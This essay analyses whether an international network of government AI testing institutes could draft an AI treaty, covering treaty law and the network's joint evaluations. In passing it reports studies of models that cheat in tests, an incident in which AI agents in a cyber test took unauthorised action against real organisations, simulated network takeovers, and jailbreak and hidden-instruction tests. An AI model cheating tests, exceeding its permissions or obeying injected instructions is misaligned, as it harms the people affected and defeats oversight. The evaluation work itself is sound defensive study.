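# Whether the International Network of AI Safety Institutes Could Draft an AI Treaty

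## The network and how treaties are drafted

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government bodies that test advanced AI models. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each member takes part through its own technical body, which may be called a safety institute, security institute, centre or office. "Institute" is the general word for all of them.

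Anyone who wants a binding international agreement on advanced AI has to say who would write it. The network is a natural candidate because its staff know the technology first-hand and already meet with their counterparts in other countries. Whether it could do the job depends a good deal on what "drafting a treaty" means, since several people and bodies contribute to the text of any treaty.

### Origins

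The network grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of 28 countries, including China, backed a general declaration on AI risk, as Hughes reported in *UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union held a smaller meeting with executives from the main AI companies. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments at that meeting planned to build their own capacity to test models and to work towards shared methods. The same day, the UK turned an existing taskforce into the world's first AI safety institute. The institute was to test new models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The US announced its own institute that month, and Japan set one up in February 2024.

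At a second summit, on 21 May 2024, the same eleven participants endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which they expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". Germany and Italy endorsed the statement but have no seat of their own in the network that followed, while Kenya has a seat but did not endorse the statement.

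The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The US institute was the network's first chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* describes a technical working meeting on AI-generated content, model testing, and risk assessment. The members called their institutes "technical organisations" in the network's *Mission Statement* (2024).

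In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and confirmed the present name. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, hosted the meeting. The UK became coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document. The network still had ten members.

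### What an institute does

Most institutes have no regulatory power. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government offices that dealt only with the safety of advanced AI. Their main activity was evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The European Union's AI Office is the exception because it also enforces the EU's AI law.

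The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has more than 100 technical staff, is the best documented member. AI companies give it access to leading models before their public release. Its staff run evaluations, publish the software they use, study how to keep models under control and brief ministers and officials. Its blog posts from the second half of 2026 include studies of biological AI tools, of models that cheat in tests and of the monitoring systems inside AI companies. Another post reports an incident during one of the institute's own cyber tests, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The closest the blog comes to diplomacy is a few bilateral arrangements, such as a 2024 agreement with the US institute on joint testing and a 2026 agreement with the Australian institute.

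An evaluation from April 2026 illustrates the daily work. UK AISI built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. Its staff estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. They gave several AI models access to the network, told them to attack, and counted the steps each one completed. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this model, from the US company Anthropic, was the first to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

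The evaluators could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no human defenders or defensive software and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. They had also capped the amount of text the model could process in each attempt, and its performance was still rising when it reached the cap. A later version of the same model finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A single figure from an evaluation therefore depends on the choice of target, text limit, model version and number of attempts, and two institutes that choose differently can get different figures for what is nominally one model.

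Much of the members' joint work aims at agreement on such choices. In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, they agreed that evaluators should state an objective in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report their uncertainty. They had not agreed on how flexible a standard report template should be, or on how much to publish when the details of a test could help someone misuse a model. The guidance they completed in July 2026 is voluntary and covers methods in more detail. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to perform at its best.

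### Treaties and declarations

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or with an international organisation, that binds its parties under international law. Most of the rules on treaties are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A document's title does not matter under those rules, so a protocol or an exchange of letters can be a treaty if the states meant to create legal obligations. Courts look for that intention mainly in the text. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that Qatar and Bahrain had bound themselves through the signed minutes of a meeting, although Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never meant to make a binding agreement.

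A declaration is a political commitment. A government that ignores one may lose goodwill, but other governments cannot hold it legally responsible for a breach. Declarations and treaties usually use different verbs. Treaty articles set out what parties "shall" do, while in the Seoul Statement the leaders "affirm" and "intend", and they list steps that their cooperation "may include", several of them only "where appropriate". The Bletchley Declaration is also a political commitment, which is partly why 28 countries could back it within two days.

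### From mandate to ratification

The Minamata Convention on Mercury, which restricts the metal's use in products and industry, is a convenient example of how a treaty is made because nearly every stage has a clear date.

The mercury treaty began with a drafting mandate, a decision by states that instructs a named body to produce treaty text. In February 2009 the governments on the governing council of the UN Environment Programme decided to convene a committee to negotiate a legally binding agreement on mercury, with a target of early 2013. Any group can write a model treaty without a mandate, and academics and campaigners often do, but no delegation has to consider it.

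Next, somebody has to write a first draft, and international law has no rule about who. For the mercury treaty, the delegations discussed the main elements and then asked the UN Environment Programme's secretariat to turn their views into a text. In other negotiations, one government brings a draft or the chair writes one. Sometimes experts do it. The International Law Commission, a body of jurists elected by the UN General Assembly, wrote the draft articles that became the Vienna Convention. Whoever writes the first draft has some influence, because it sets the structure of the agreement and anyone who wants a clause removed has to argue for removing it.

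Delegations, made up mostly of diplomats, lawyers and ministry officials, then negotiate under instructions from their governments. They go through the text article by article, put square brackets around the words they dispute, and remove the brackets as they settle each point. Negotiators of the mercury treaty needed five sessions between June 2010 and January 2013.

Adoption fixes a treaty's wording. Governments adopted the mercury convention at a conference in Japan in October 2013. Under the Vienna Convention's default rules, adoption requires the consent of all the participating states, or a two-thirds vote at an international conference. A person acting for a state normally needs full powers, a document in which the state authorises them to negotiate, adopt or sign a treaty. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers are exempt, but the director of an AI institute would need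 the document.

States can sign a treaty once it is adopted, often on the same day. For most large treaties, signing signals support and obliges the state not to undermine the agreement in the meantime, but does not make the state a party. A state becomes a party by ratifying the treaty, which means formally accepting it as binding, usually after approval at home. In the US, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, but presidents join many international agreements by other routes. The US joined the mercury convention without a Senate vote. The convention entered into force in August 2017, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification and eight and a half years after the mandate.

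Four kinds of participant do the work along the way, and it is easy to run them together:

- The chair runs the meetings, looks for compromises and, when talks stall, may put forward a text of his or her own. A chair who seems to favour one side soon loses the use of that power.
- The secretariat organises the sessions, compiles proposals, prepares drafts on request and keeps the official record. It has no vote.
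- The delegations decide. Every word in the final text is there because they accepted it.
- An expert group answers technical questions, such as which products contain mercury and what could replace it. It may suggest wording, and the delegations are free to ignore it.

In a negotiation about AI, some of an institute's staff would probably serve on their own country's delegation. They would then act for their government, not for the network. The two roles are already hard to separate. In its account of the network's work, CAISI (2026) said it would both promote sound measurement science and "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

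### Main text and technical annexes

Many treaties on technical subjects have a main text and technical annexes. The main text sets out the obligations, the institutions and the rules for joining, leaving and settling disputes. The annexes contain the definitions, thresholds, lists and procedures that specify what the obligations mean in practice. In the mercury convention, for example, one article requires parties to stop making and trading certain products, and an annex lists those products, such as types of battery, lamp and thermometer, with a deadline for each.

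The split between main text and annexes is mostly for speed. A change to the main text of the mercury convention takes effect only after three quarters of the parties have ratified it, and then only for those that have. A change to an existing annex takes effect after a year for nearly every party that has not objected. An annex is still part of the treaty and binds the parties just as the articles do, so they have to adopt it and its amendments no matter who drafts them. A looser method is incorporation by reference, in which a treaty clause gives legal effect to a standard that another body writes and updates.

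The split between articles and annexes would matter more for AI than it did for mercury. An article obliging parties to test powerful models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks before release could stand for decades. An annex would have to specify the simulated network, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the score that triggers a further duty. These details go out of date fast, so an annex that took eight years to change would be useless long before it was updated. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts.

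### Four roles for the network

"Drafting" could therefore mean any of four things, and they ask very different things of the network.

1. As the negotiating forum, it would be the place where states bargain over the whole agreement. Its members would have to send delegations with authority to commit their governments, and it would need a secretariat and rules of procedure. It would also need the right states in the room, and China is not a member.
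2. As the author of the first draft, it would write a text that states then negotiate elsewhere. For that it would need a mandate, and people who can write treaty law as well as people who can test models.
3. As the author of the technical annexes, it would write the definitions, thresholds and test procedures, and perhaps revise them as models change. The institutes would have to agree on methods closely enough for the results to carry legal consequences.
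4. As an adviser, it would answer the negotiators' questions and write no treaty text at all. It would need an invitation, and enough trust from the delegations for its answers to count.

A body can hold one of these roles without the others. The International Law Commission wrote the first draft of the Vienna Convention, but states negotiated the final text at a separate conference and changed parts of the draft before adopting it.

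## What the founding documents and treaty law allow

The three texts that created and renamed the network do not contain the word "treaty", but they do not rule out work on one. Whether the network could lawfully draft a treaty therefore depends mostly on what governments let their institutes do and on which steps in treaty-making require formal authority.

### The network's own texts

The Seoul Statement of Intent carries the most political weight of the three because leaders endorsed it. They annexed it to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which mentions "nurturing networks between these organizations". In the annex, which the UK government published, the leaders listed things their countries might do together, such as building evaluations and monitoring harms. They came closest to rule-making when they stated an intention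 to "promote the development and adoption of international standards". These standards are technical specifications that companies and agencies usually follow by choice, so promoting them falls well short of writing duties for states. The leaders did not name the network's members, set a date for its creation or assign anyone to set it up.

The Mission Statement of November 2024 comes from a lower level of government. The heads of the institutes agreed on it among themselves, and they could not give the network powers they did not have. They acknowledged this limit with the phrase "in line with our mandates". They described the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as "a forum that brings together technical expertise", and planned work on research, testing, guidance and outreach to other countries. But they called this list "a first step", so a larger role later would not contradict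 the statement.

The public record of the December 2025 change is a press release from the UK government. It provides no staff or money for the UK's new role as Network Coordinator and no authority over the other members, although the title sounds like the head of a secretariat. The AI Security Institute later said that the UK would lead the writing of best-practice documents in 2026. After meeting in Seoul that July, the members planned more of these documents, with AI agents as a priority.

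No text gives the network legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and sign agreements in its own name. The network also has no secretariat, budget, voting rule or procedure for admitting members. These gaps would make drafting a treaty awkward but probably not impossible. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe had no legal personality either, and NATO and Warsaw Pact states still negotiated the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe within its framework. However, those states sent diplomats with negotiating instructions, whereas the network's members send people who run evaluations.

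### Where the institutes sit

The network has no powers of its own, so it can only do what its members can do. Araujo and colleagues traced where the first institutes sit within their governments. The table shows where five of them sit and which authority controls treaty negotiations in each jurisdiction.

| Institute | Location | Who authorises treaty negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office |
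| CAISI (US) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Department of State |
| Japan's institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Cabinet, through the Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Council of the European Union |
| Singapore's institute | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | Cabinet and Ministry of Foreign Affairs |

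None of the five sits in a foreign ministry, and Singapore's is at a university. The people who attend the network's meetings don't come from foreign ministries either. The Australian Government's list of representatives at a meeting in Vancouver included Oliver Ilott, Akiko Murakami and Lucilla Sioli, who then ran the British, Japanese and EU bodies.

Araujo and colleagues think the lack of regulatory powers kept the early institutes small and quick and spared them political complications. A role in treaty-making could weaken these advantages, even if it were legal.

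### Who can act for a state

Under Article 7 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a person needs full powers to adopt a treaty's text, authenticate it (confirm the definitive version, often by initialling it) or express the state's consent to be bound. Full powers are a document authorising someone to represent the state. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers are exempt, as are ambassadors who adopt a text with their host country and delegates accredited by a state to a conference or an international organisation. States can also waive the document if their practice shows that they meant to.

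If an institute's director adopted a treaty text without full powers, the act would have no legal effect under Article 8 unless the state later confirmed it. A similar case arose in 1951, when a delegate signed a convention on the names of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, although only Norway had authorised him. Sweden later ratified the convention, which made the signature valid.

Writing a draft is not one of the three acts. The Convention's definition of full powers includes documents that authorise someone to negotiate, but Article 7 does not require such a document for negotiating or drafting. The US has never ratified the Convention, but it accepts most of its rules as customary law. International law therefore allows an institute's staff to write a complete AI treaty, though domestic law sets tighter limits.

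### Clearance in Washington and Brussels

The federal regulations in the eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) apply to every US agency, including NIST and therefore CAISI. An agency must consult the State Department through the Circular 175 procedure before negotiating or concluding a binding international agreement. The agency submits a draft or detailed summary, the legal authority it plans to use, and any effects on the budget. The department tries to finish most consultations within 30 days, and one consultation can cover a series of similar agreements.

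Under this procedure an agency may well have a draft treaty before it has permission to negotiate, since its request for permission includes a draft. Until then, it may not bargain over the draft with foreign governments. Drafting and negotiating would be hard to keep separate inside the network. If staff from ten government bodies met to agree on the wording of their own governments' duties, State Department lawyers could reasonably call it a negotiation. A paper that set out several options, with the technical case for each, would be much less likely to be seen as one. Even a non-binding text can require consultation if it is likely to have a significant effect on US foreign policy, and the regulations contain no exemption for technical subjects.

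Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2020, consolidated version) sets out how the EU makes treaties. The Commission recommends opening negotiations. The Council, where the national governments sit, decides whether to open them, names the negotiator and can issue instructions. It later authorises the signature and concludes the agreement. The Council normally acts by qualified majority, so a single government usually has no veto. An AI treaty would probably also need the European Parliament's consent, because consent is required in fields where the Parliament and Council legislate jointly, as they did for the EU's AI law.

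The AI Office could not open a negotiation on its own, but as part of the Commission it could supply members of the negotiating team. In a close precedent, the Commission represented the EU when the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, negotiated a convention on AI. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the Commission's delegation included staff from the EU's fundamental rights agency and data protection supervisor.

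Article 218 also applies after a treaty is in force. When a treaty body is about to adopt an act with legal effects, the Council must first settle the EU's position. The EU's Court of Justice read this rule broadly in a 2014 case about the International Organisation of Vine and Wine. The organisation's recommendations on winemaking were not binding and the EU was not a member, but the Court held that the rule applied because EU law drew on the recommendations. If an AI treaty gave legal force to test methods that the network updated, the AI Office probably could not agree to each update by itself. The Council can authorise the negotiator in advance to accept changes under a simplified procedure, and can attach conditions. A treaty with frequently updated annexes would need an arrangement like this.

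### Memoranda between institutes

Institutes sign documents with one another. On 1 April 2024 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on cooperation between their two institutes. They planned a common approach to testing, at least one joint test on a publicly available model, and staff exchanges. Araujo and colleagues found similar bilateral agreements, mostly among the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Japan.

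A memorandum like this is quick to make because, like a declaration, it creates no legal obligations, and neither legislature had to approve the UK–US one. Under US regulations, though, an agreement between two agencies counts as an international agreement if the parties intend it to be binding and it meets the other criteria. One example in the regulations is continuing scientific cooperation that involves pooling data, which is similar to what the institutes do. So if CAISI and its partners wanted to turn their memoranda into binding commitments to test each other's models, they would have to follow the Circular 175 procedure.

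Memoranda still show that the institutes can agree on a text with foreign counterparts, but they provide little evidence that the same people could agree on one that required their governments to give something up.

### Could a body without a mandate draft a treaty?

The legal case against the network is roughly that only states and international organisations can make treaties, and the network is neither. Anyone who makes a treaty for a state needs authority to do so, which the institutes' staff lack. At least two of the most important members, the US and the EU, also forbid their officials to open negotiations without clearance from above. On this view, a body with no diplomatic mandate cannot draft a treaty.

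Each premise is more or less right, but the premises are about negotiating and concluding treaties, so the conclusion about drafting them does not follow. If the argument worked, it would also count against the International Law Commission, which drafted the Vienna Convention even though its members sit as individual experts and hold no full powers.

A better version of the argument is that the Commission's members are independent, whereas the institutes are government offices. Other countries would read a draft from the network as the shared position of ten governments, so those governments would want to control it. Their foreign ministries would insist on clearing the text, and the drafting would in effect become a negotiation. This prediction seems right, and it describes a serious practical obstacle to any unofficial draft. But governments that want a draft can remove the obstacle by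 deciding who should write it.

### The Council of Europe's committee

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the best test of how much such a decision can do. From 2019 to 2021, a preliminary committee studied whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain, according to the Council of Europe's *Former committees*. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the 46 member governments, then created a Committee on Artificial Intelligence, starting in January 2022.

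In the Council of Europe's two-page founding document, *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), ministers told the new committee to "establish an international negotiation process" and deliver a legal instrument by 15 November 2023. They asked each government to send representatives "of the highest possible rank" in digital governance and the law around AI, and gave each member one vote. The US, Canada, Japan and the EU could take part without voting. The ministers initially left open whether the instrument would be binding, but in June 2022 they asked for a binding one, as Digital Policy Alert's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records.

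The planned budget for 2023 was only about €222,000 for travel, interpretation, translation and printing, and the secretariat had one and a half posts. These figures leave out the delegates' salaries and the organisation's existing buildings and legal staff, but they suggest that the network's lack of a budget is one of its smaller problems.

The committee first met in April 2022. By its second meeting, in September, members were already commenting on a "Zero Draft", according to *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the International Chamber of Commerce, an observer. In January 2023 the committee moved the detailed drafting into a group open only to prospective parties, excluding civil society observers. The committee published a consolidated working draft in July 2023 and finished a second reading that December. By then it had missed its deadline,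 which the Council of Europe extended to the end of April 2024.

Delegates completed the text at the tenth meeting, in March 2024. The ministers adopted it on 17 May, about 25 months after the first meeting, and opened it for signature on 5 September. The UK, the US and the EU signed that day, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. At least half of the network's members have therefore already signed an AI treaty. Ratification has been slower. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it only in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

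So states can create a drafting mandate for AI with a short document and get a treaty text in a little over two years. But the example is weaker evidence that the network could draft a treaty than it first appears.

The organisation's statute already gave the Committee of Ministers the power to set up committees, and it had rules of procedure ready for them. The network's ten members have no such common body, so their leaders or ministers would have to agree on a mandate, at a summit or by an exchange of letters, and then write the rules of procedure.

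An international decision also leads to domestic ones. The EU's Council authorised the Commission to negotiate the convention only in November 2022, seven months after the committee first met and two months after delegates began discussing the draft.

The most important difference is who did the work. The ministers asked governments for people who knew the law and could speak for their states, rather than telling an existing group of technical staff to write a treaty. If the network's members did the same, they would probably get a committee with the network's name but few of its current people. The convention is also an easier kind of text for lawyers to write, because it sets out general principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee put its detailed method for assessing the risks of AI systems in a separate, non-binding document.

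### How the four roles stand in law

The members would need no new legal power to act as advisers. They already said in the Mission Statement that they aim to "help governments and society understand the risks" of advanced AI, and answering a negotiating committee's technical questions fits within that aim. They would need an invitation and, in practice, the approval of their own ministries.

International law does not prohibit the network from writing a first draft either. A mandate would help the institutes avoid an argument with their foreign ministries about whether they had started to negotiate. CAISI would be wise to get State Department clearance before agreeing to any joint wording. The network would need treaty lawyers, but that is a staffing problem rather than a legal one.

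Anyone, including the network, can propose a threshold or test procedure for the technical annexes, which the parties can then adopt. The network could revise one afterwards with legal effect only if the treaty itself gave it that power, and the EU would need either a Council position for each revision or an authorisation in advance. The US regulations do not normally treat documents that only fill in the technical content of an existing agreement as new international agreements, but this would be harder to apply to a new threshold that triggered new duties for states.

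The only role the law bars the network from playing in its present form is that of a negotiating forum. CAISI and the AI Office may not negotiate a treaty without clearance, and a text adopted by the institutes' directors on their own would bind nobody. The ten governments could change this by sending authorised delegations, but that would create a diplomatic conference, which they could set up just as easily without the network.

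## What the joint testing exercises showed

The network is legally free to propose technical annexes, but that freedom is of little use unless its institutes can agree on how to test a model. The best evidence on whether they can comes from three joint testing exercises held between October 2024 and July 2025. In these exercises, several institutes ran the same evaluations on the same models and compared methods and results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise as of October 2026.

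### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes began with Llama-3.1 405B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. They used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One contains school maths problems, another contains reading-comprehension questions (some with no answer in the text), and the third tests the model in 14 languages. The teams knew that the maths and reading questions were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model, but they wanted to learn how to run a test together, as they explained in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

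On the maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore still measured 89.9% correct answers, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how long they let the model reason. After they removed these differences, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. The UK and the US remained 1.6 points apart, a little more than their stated margins of error.

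Scores differed more on the reading benchmark, though this time nobody had made a mistake. The US scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The American team had tuned detailed instructions for this benchmark and had the model reason before it answered, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. A rule with a threshold of 80 would have applied to the model based on the US score, but not on the other two.

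Experts can fix a bug by comparing their work, but they can't settle how hard to push a model that way, because the answer depends on the purpose of the test. Testers should tune the instructions if they want to know the worst a model could do, but probably not if they want to know what ordinary users will get. The institutes therefore reported a range of scores across different approaches. That is sensible for research, but a company could not use a range to determine whether it had exceeded a legal limit.

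### Ten languages

Singapore and Japan led a larger group for the multilingual exercise, and the UK ran a separate part on hacking. The network presented a summary in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

The institutes translated up to 699 English prompts into nine languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, along with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Singapore ran the prompts on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and used a third model to rate whether each answer was acceptable. Reviewers at the institutes rated the same answers, and their ratings took precedence over the model's.

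On average, the better model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The models were usually a little safer in English, and no language fell more than about 10 to 15 points behind it. They were weakest against jailbreaks, with at least one model handling only about half of them acceptably in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, English trailed the best of the other languages by 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. These figures come from a single run in each language, so small differences may not mean much.

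The more useful finding for anyone writing test rules is that the judge model disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the February summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had pointed to languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Japanese has plenty of it, so scarce data can't be the whole explanation.

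One prompt shows how disagreements between the judge model and human reviewers usually arose. A user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it was good enough for a DNA test. The model explained what such a test needs and added some legal warnings. The judge model accepted the answer because it contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because it amounted to help.

Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some of the prompts no longer described any misuse under Canadian law. A treaty that required companies to make their models refuse help with crime would have the same problem, because its parties would have different criminal codes.

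In the hacking part, the UK had Mistral Large attempt 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark in English and Korean, ten times in each language. The UK also ran 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark ten times each. Having learned from the pilot, the institutes agreed on the prompts and software before they started. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, this saved much of the work of reconciling results afterwards. The summary contains no success rates for either benchmark.

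### Agents

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email, files or a command line to carry out tasks. Nine of the ten members took part. The US did not, although the Australian Government lists it among those at the Vancouver meeting where the network released the results. The British-led part of the exercise also used an American version of Cybench that CAISI had published.

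*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both parts. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its staff gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly malicious. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were innocent requests that a careless agent could handle in a harmful way, such as posting a batch of messages when one contains a password.

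A large closed model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and a small open one passed between 14% and 35%. These rates are low, but not every failure was harmful, because agents also failed if they refused an innocent request or could not work the tools. Passes could also be misleading. On the leak tasks, the small model scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian reviewers suspected that it was no more careful in Farsi and could not follow the hidden instructions. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

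The two judge models that scored the agents did worse than the judge in the multilingual exercise. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were mostly too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. Human reviewers also disagreed with one another, such as on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

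In the hacking part, the British, Australian and EU institutes tested two open models on Cybench and on an easier benchmark, Intercode, which has 79 tasks. They then changed one setting at a time. Most changes had little effect, and the choice of benchmark mattered far more than anything else. With the standard instructions, the two models solved about 68% and 57% of Intercode but only about 10% and 8% of Cybench. Results also varied between attempts at the same task, with one model both succeeding and failing on 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks and the other on 45. About five attempts per task were enough to steady the average, and another five added little.

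Some failures were the testers' fault. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of one agent's 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The agents could often have worked around these faults, so the search only suggests that the success rates were too low, not by how much.

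Doubling the text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments) barely raised the success rate. Seah and colleagues warned that this result might not hold for stronger models, and UK AISI later found that it did not hold for Mythos Preview.

The account of the exercise is also inconsistent. In the main analysis, one model's success rate falls when the testers increase the randomness of its output, but the closing summary attributes the fall to the other model. The French chapter gives the large model's pass rate in English as 60%, while the Canadian chapter gives 57.1%. Mistakes like these do little harm in a research report, but a company's lawyers would soon find them in an annex that triggers legal duties.

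### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues read the published accounts of all three exercises and recorded what each institute did. The table shows how many exercises each institute led, wholly or in part, and how many it ran models in itself.

| Institute | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
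| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

Singapore and the UK did most of the work that determines a test's results. Singapore wrote the guides for human reviewers and ran the main multilingual, fraud and leak tests on its own platform, Moonshot. The UK led the hacking tests and supplied the software for them, Inspect. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and scored the results with its own instruments. Adan and colleagues point out that the published accounts may understate what the other institutes did, and that Canada, for one, may have chosen its role.

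Two institutes mostly set the method, while the others helped to apply it and criticised it, so the exercises are weaker evidence of agreement among ten institutes than the list of participants suggests. This isn't much of a drawback for drafting, because a few people write most technical texts and a larger group corrects them. It matters more once a treaty is in force, because a government that can't rerun a test has to take another government's word for the result. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a test.

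### The guidance of July 2026

The guidance the institutes completed in Seoul is better evidence that all ten can agree on methods. They took about seven months to go from the San Diego workshops to a finished text, and published a list of agreed principles along the way. The AI Security Institute describes the guidance's four topics, which quite closely match the problems the institutes had run into.

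- Evaluators should define what they want to find out and choose benchmarks that fit. In the agent exercise, the choice of benchmark had mattered more than any other setting.
- They should make results comparable by attending to the settings under which the model produces its answers and to the criteria for scoring them. The gap on the maths problems in the pilot came from details of this kind.
- They should work in rounds on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance, and go as far as the purpose of the test requires. The pilot teams had differed on this in the reading benchmark.
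- They should keep proper logs, track results and look for bugs, such as a wrong file name in the instructions.

The guidance from the network, which abbreviates its new name as NAAIMES, builds on existing documents, especially NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests from CAISI's parent agency (NAAIMES, 2026). The network's text is meant to complement that guide with more specific advice for outside evaluators, particularly on elicitation. Having one member's text as a starting point probably helps to explain the ten members' speed. The network might draft an annex in the same way, with one institute supplying a national document and the others adapting it, though governments outside the network might be less happy to start from an American text.

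The guidance in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) covers only automated evaluations, in which no human directly judges the individual answers and a language model often does the scoring. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, so they are a natural place to begin. But the network's own exercises had shown that automated judges often make mistakes, especially when scoring agents.

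Individual institutes have published their own papers on several harder questions. Singapore's covers testing a whole AI system, including the tools and software around the model, in a realistic setting. It recommends measuring how the system reached a result as well as the result itself. France's institute advises evaluators with little time or money to ask first which decision a test will inform, then to run light tests and investigate further only where these find something. Each paper gives one institute's view, so none of them shows that the ten agree.

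At least one open question bears directly on a treaty. According to the AI Security Institute, as of February 2026 the members had not settled whether an evaluation should rest on a "risk model", a theory of how what it measures could lead to real-world harm. Without a risk model, it is hard to explain why a particular score should oblige a company to act.

### Limits, rivals and secrets

The institutes have not tried to set limits on risk together, and agreeing on how to measure risk does not mean they would agree on how much to allow. In the February 2025 summary, they warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) suggests that institutes can share standards for estimating risks, while each country may rightly want to set its own thresholds. If so, the institutes could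 draft the method in an annex, but their governments would have to set the thresholds that trigger legal duties.

The exercises also took place among friendly governments with nothing at stake. When the pilot scores differed, Singapore shared its code and logs, and its score rose by more than six points. A government might instead defend its first result or refuse to release its logs if a corrected score would delay its leading company's next product. The three exercises do not show how the institutes would behave under such pressure, let alone how rival governments would.

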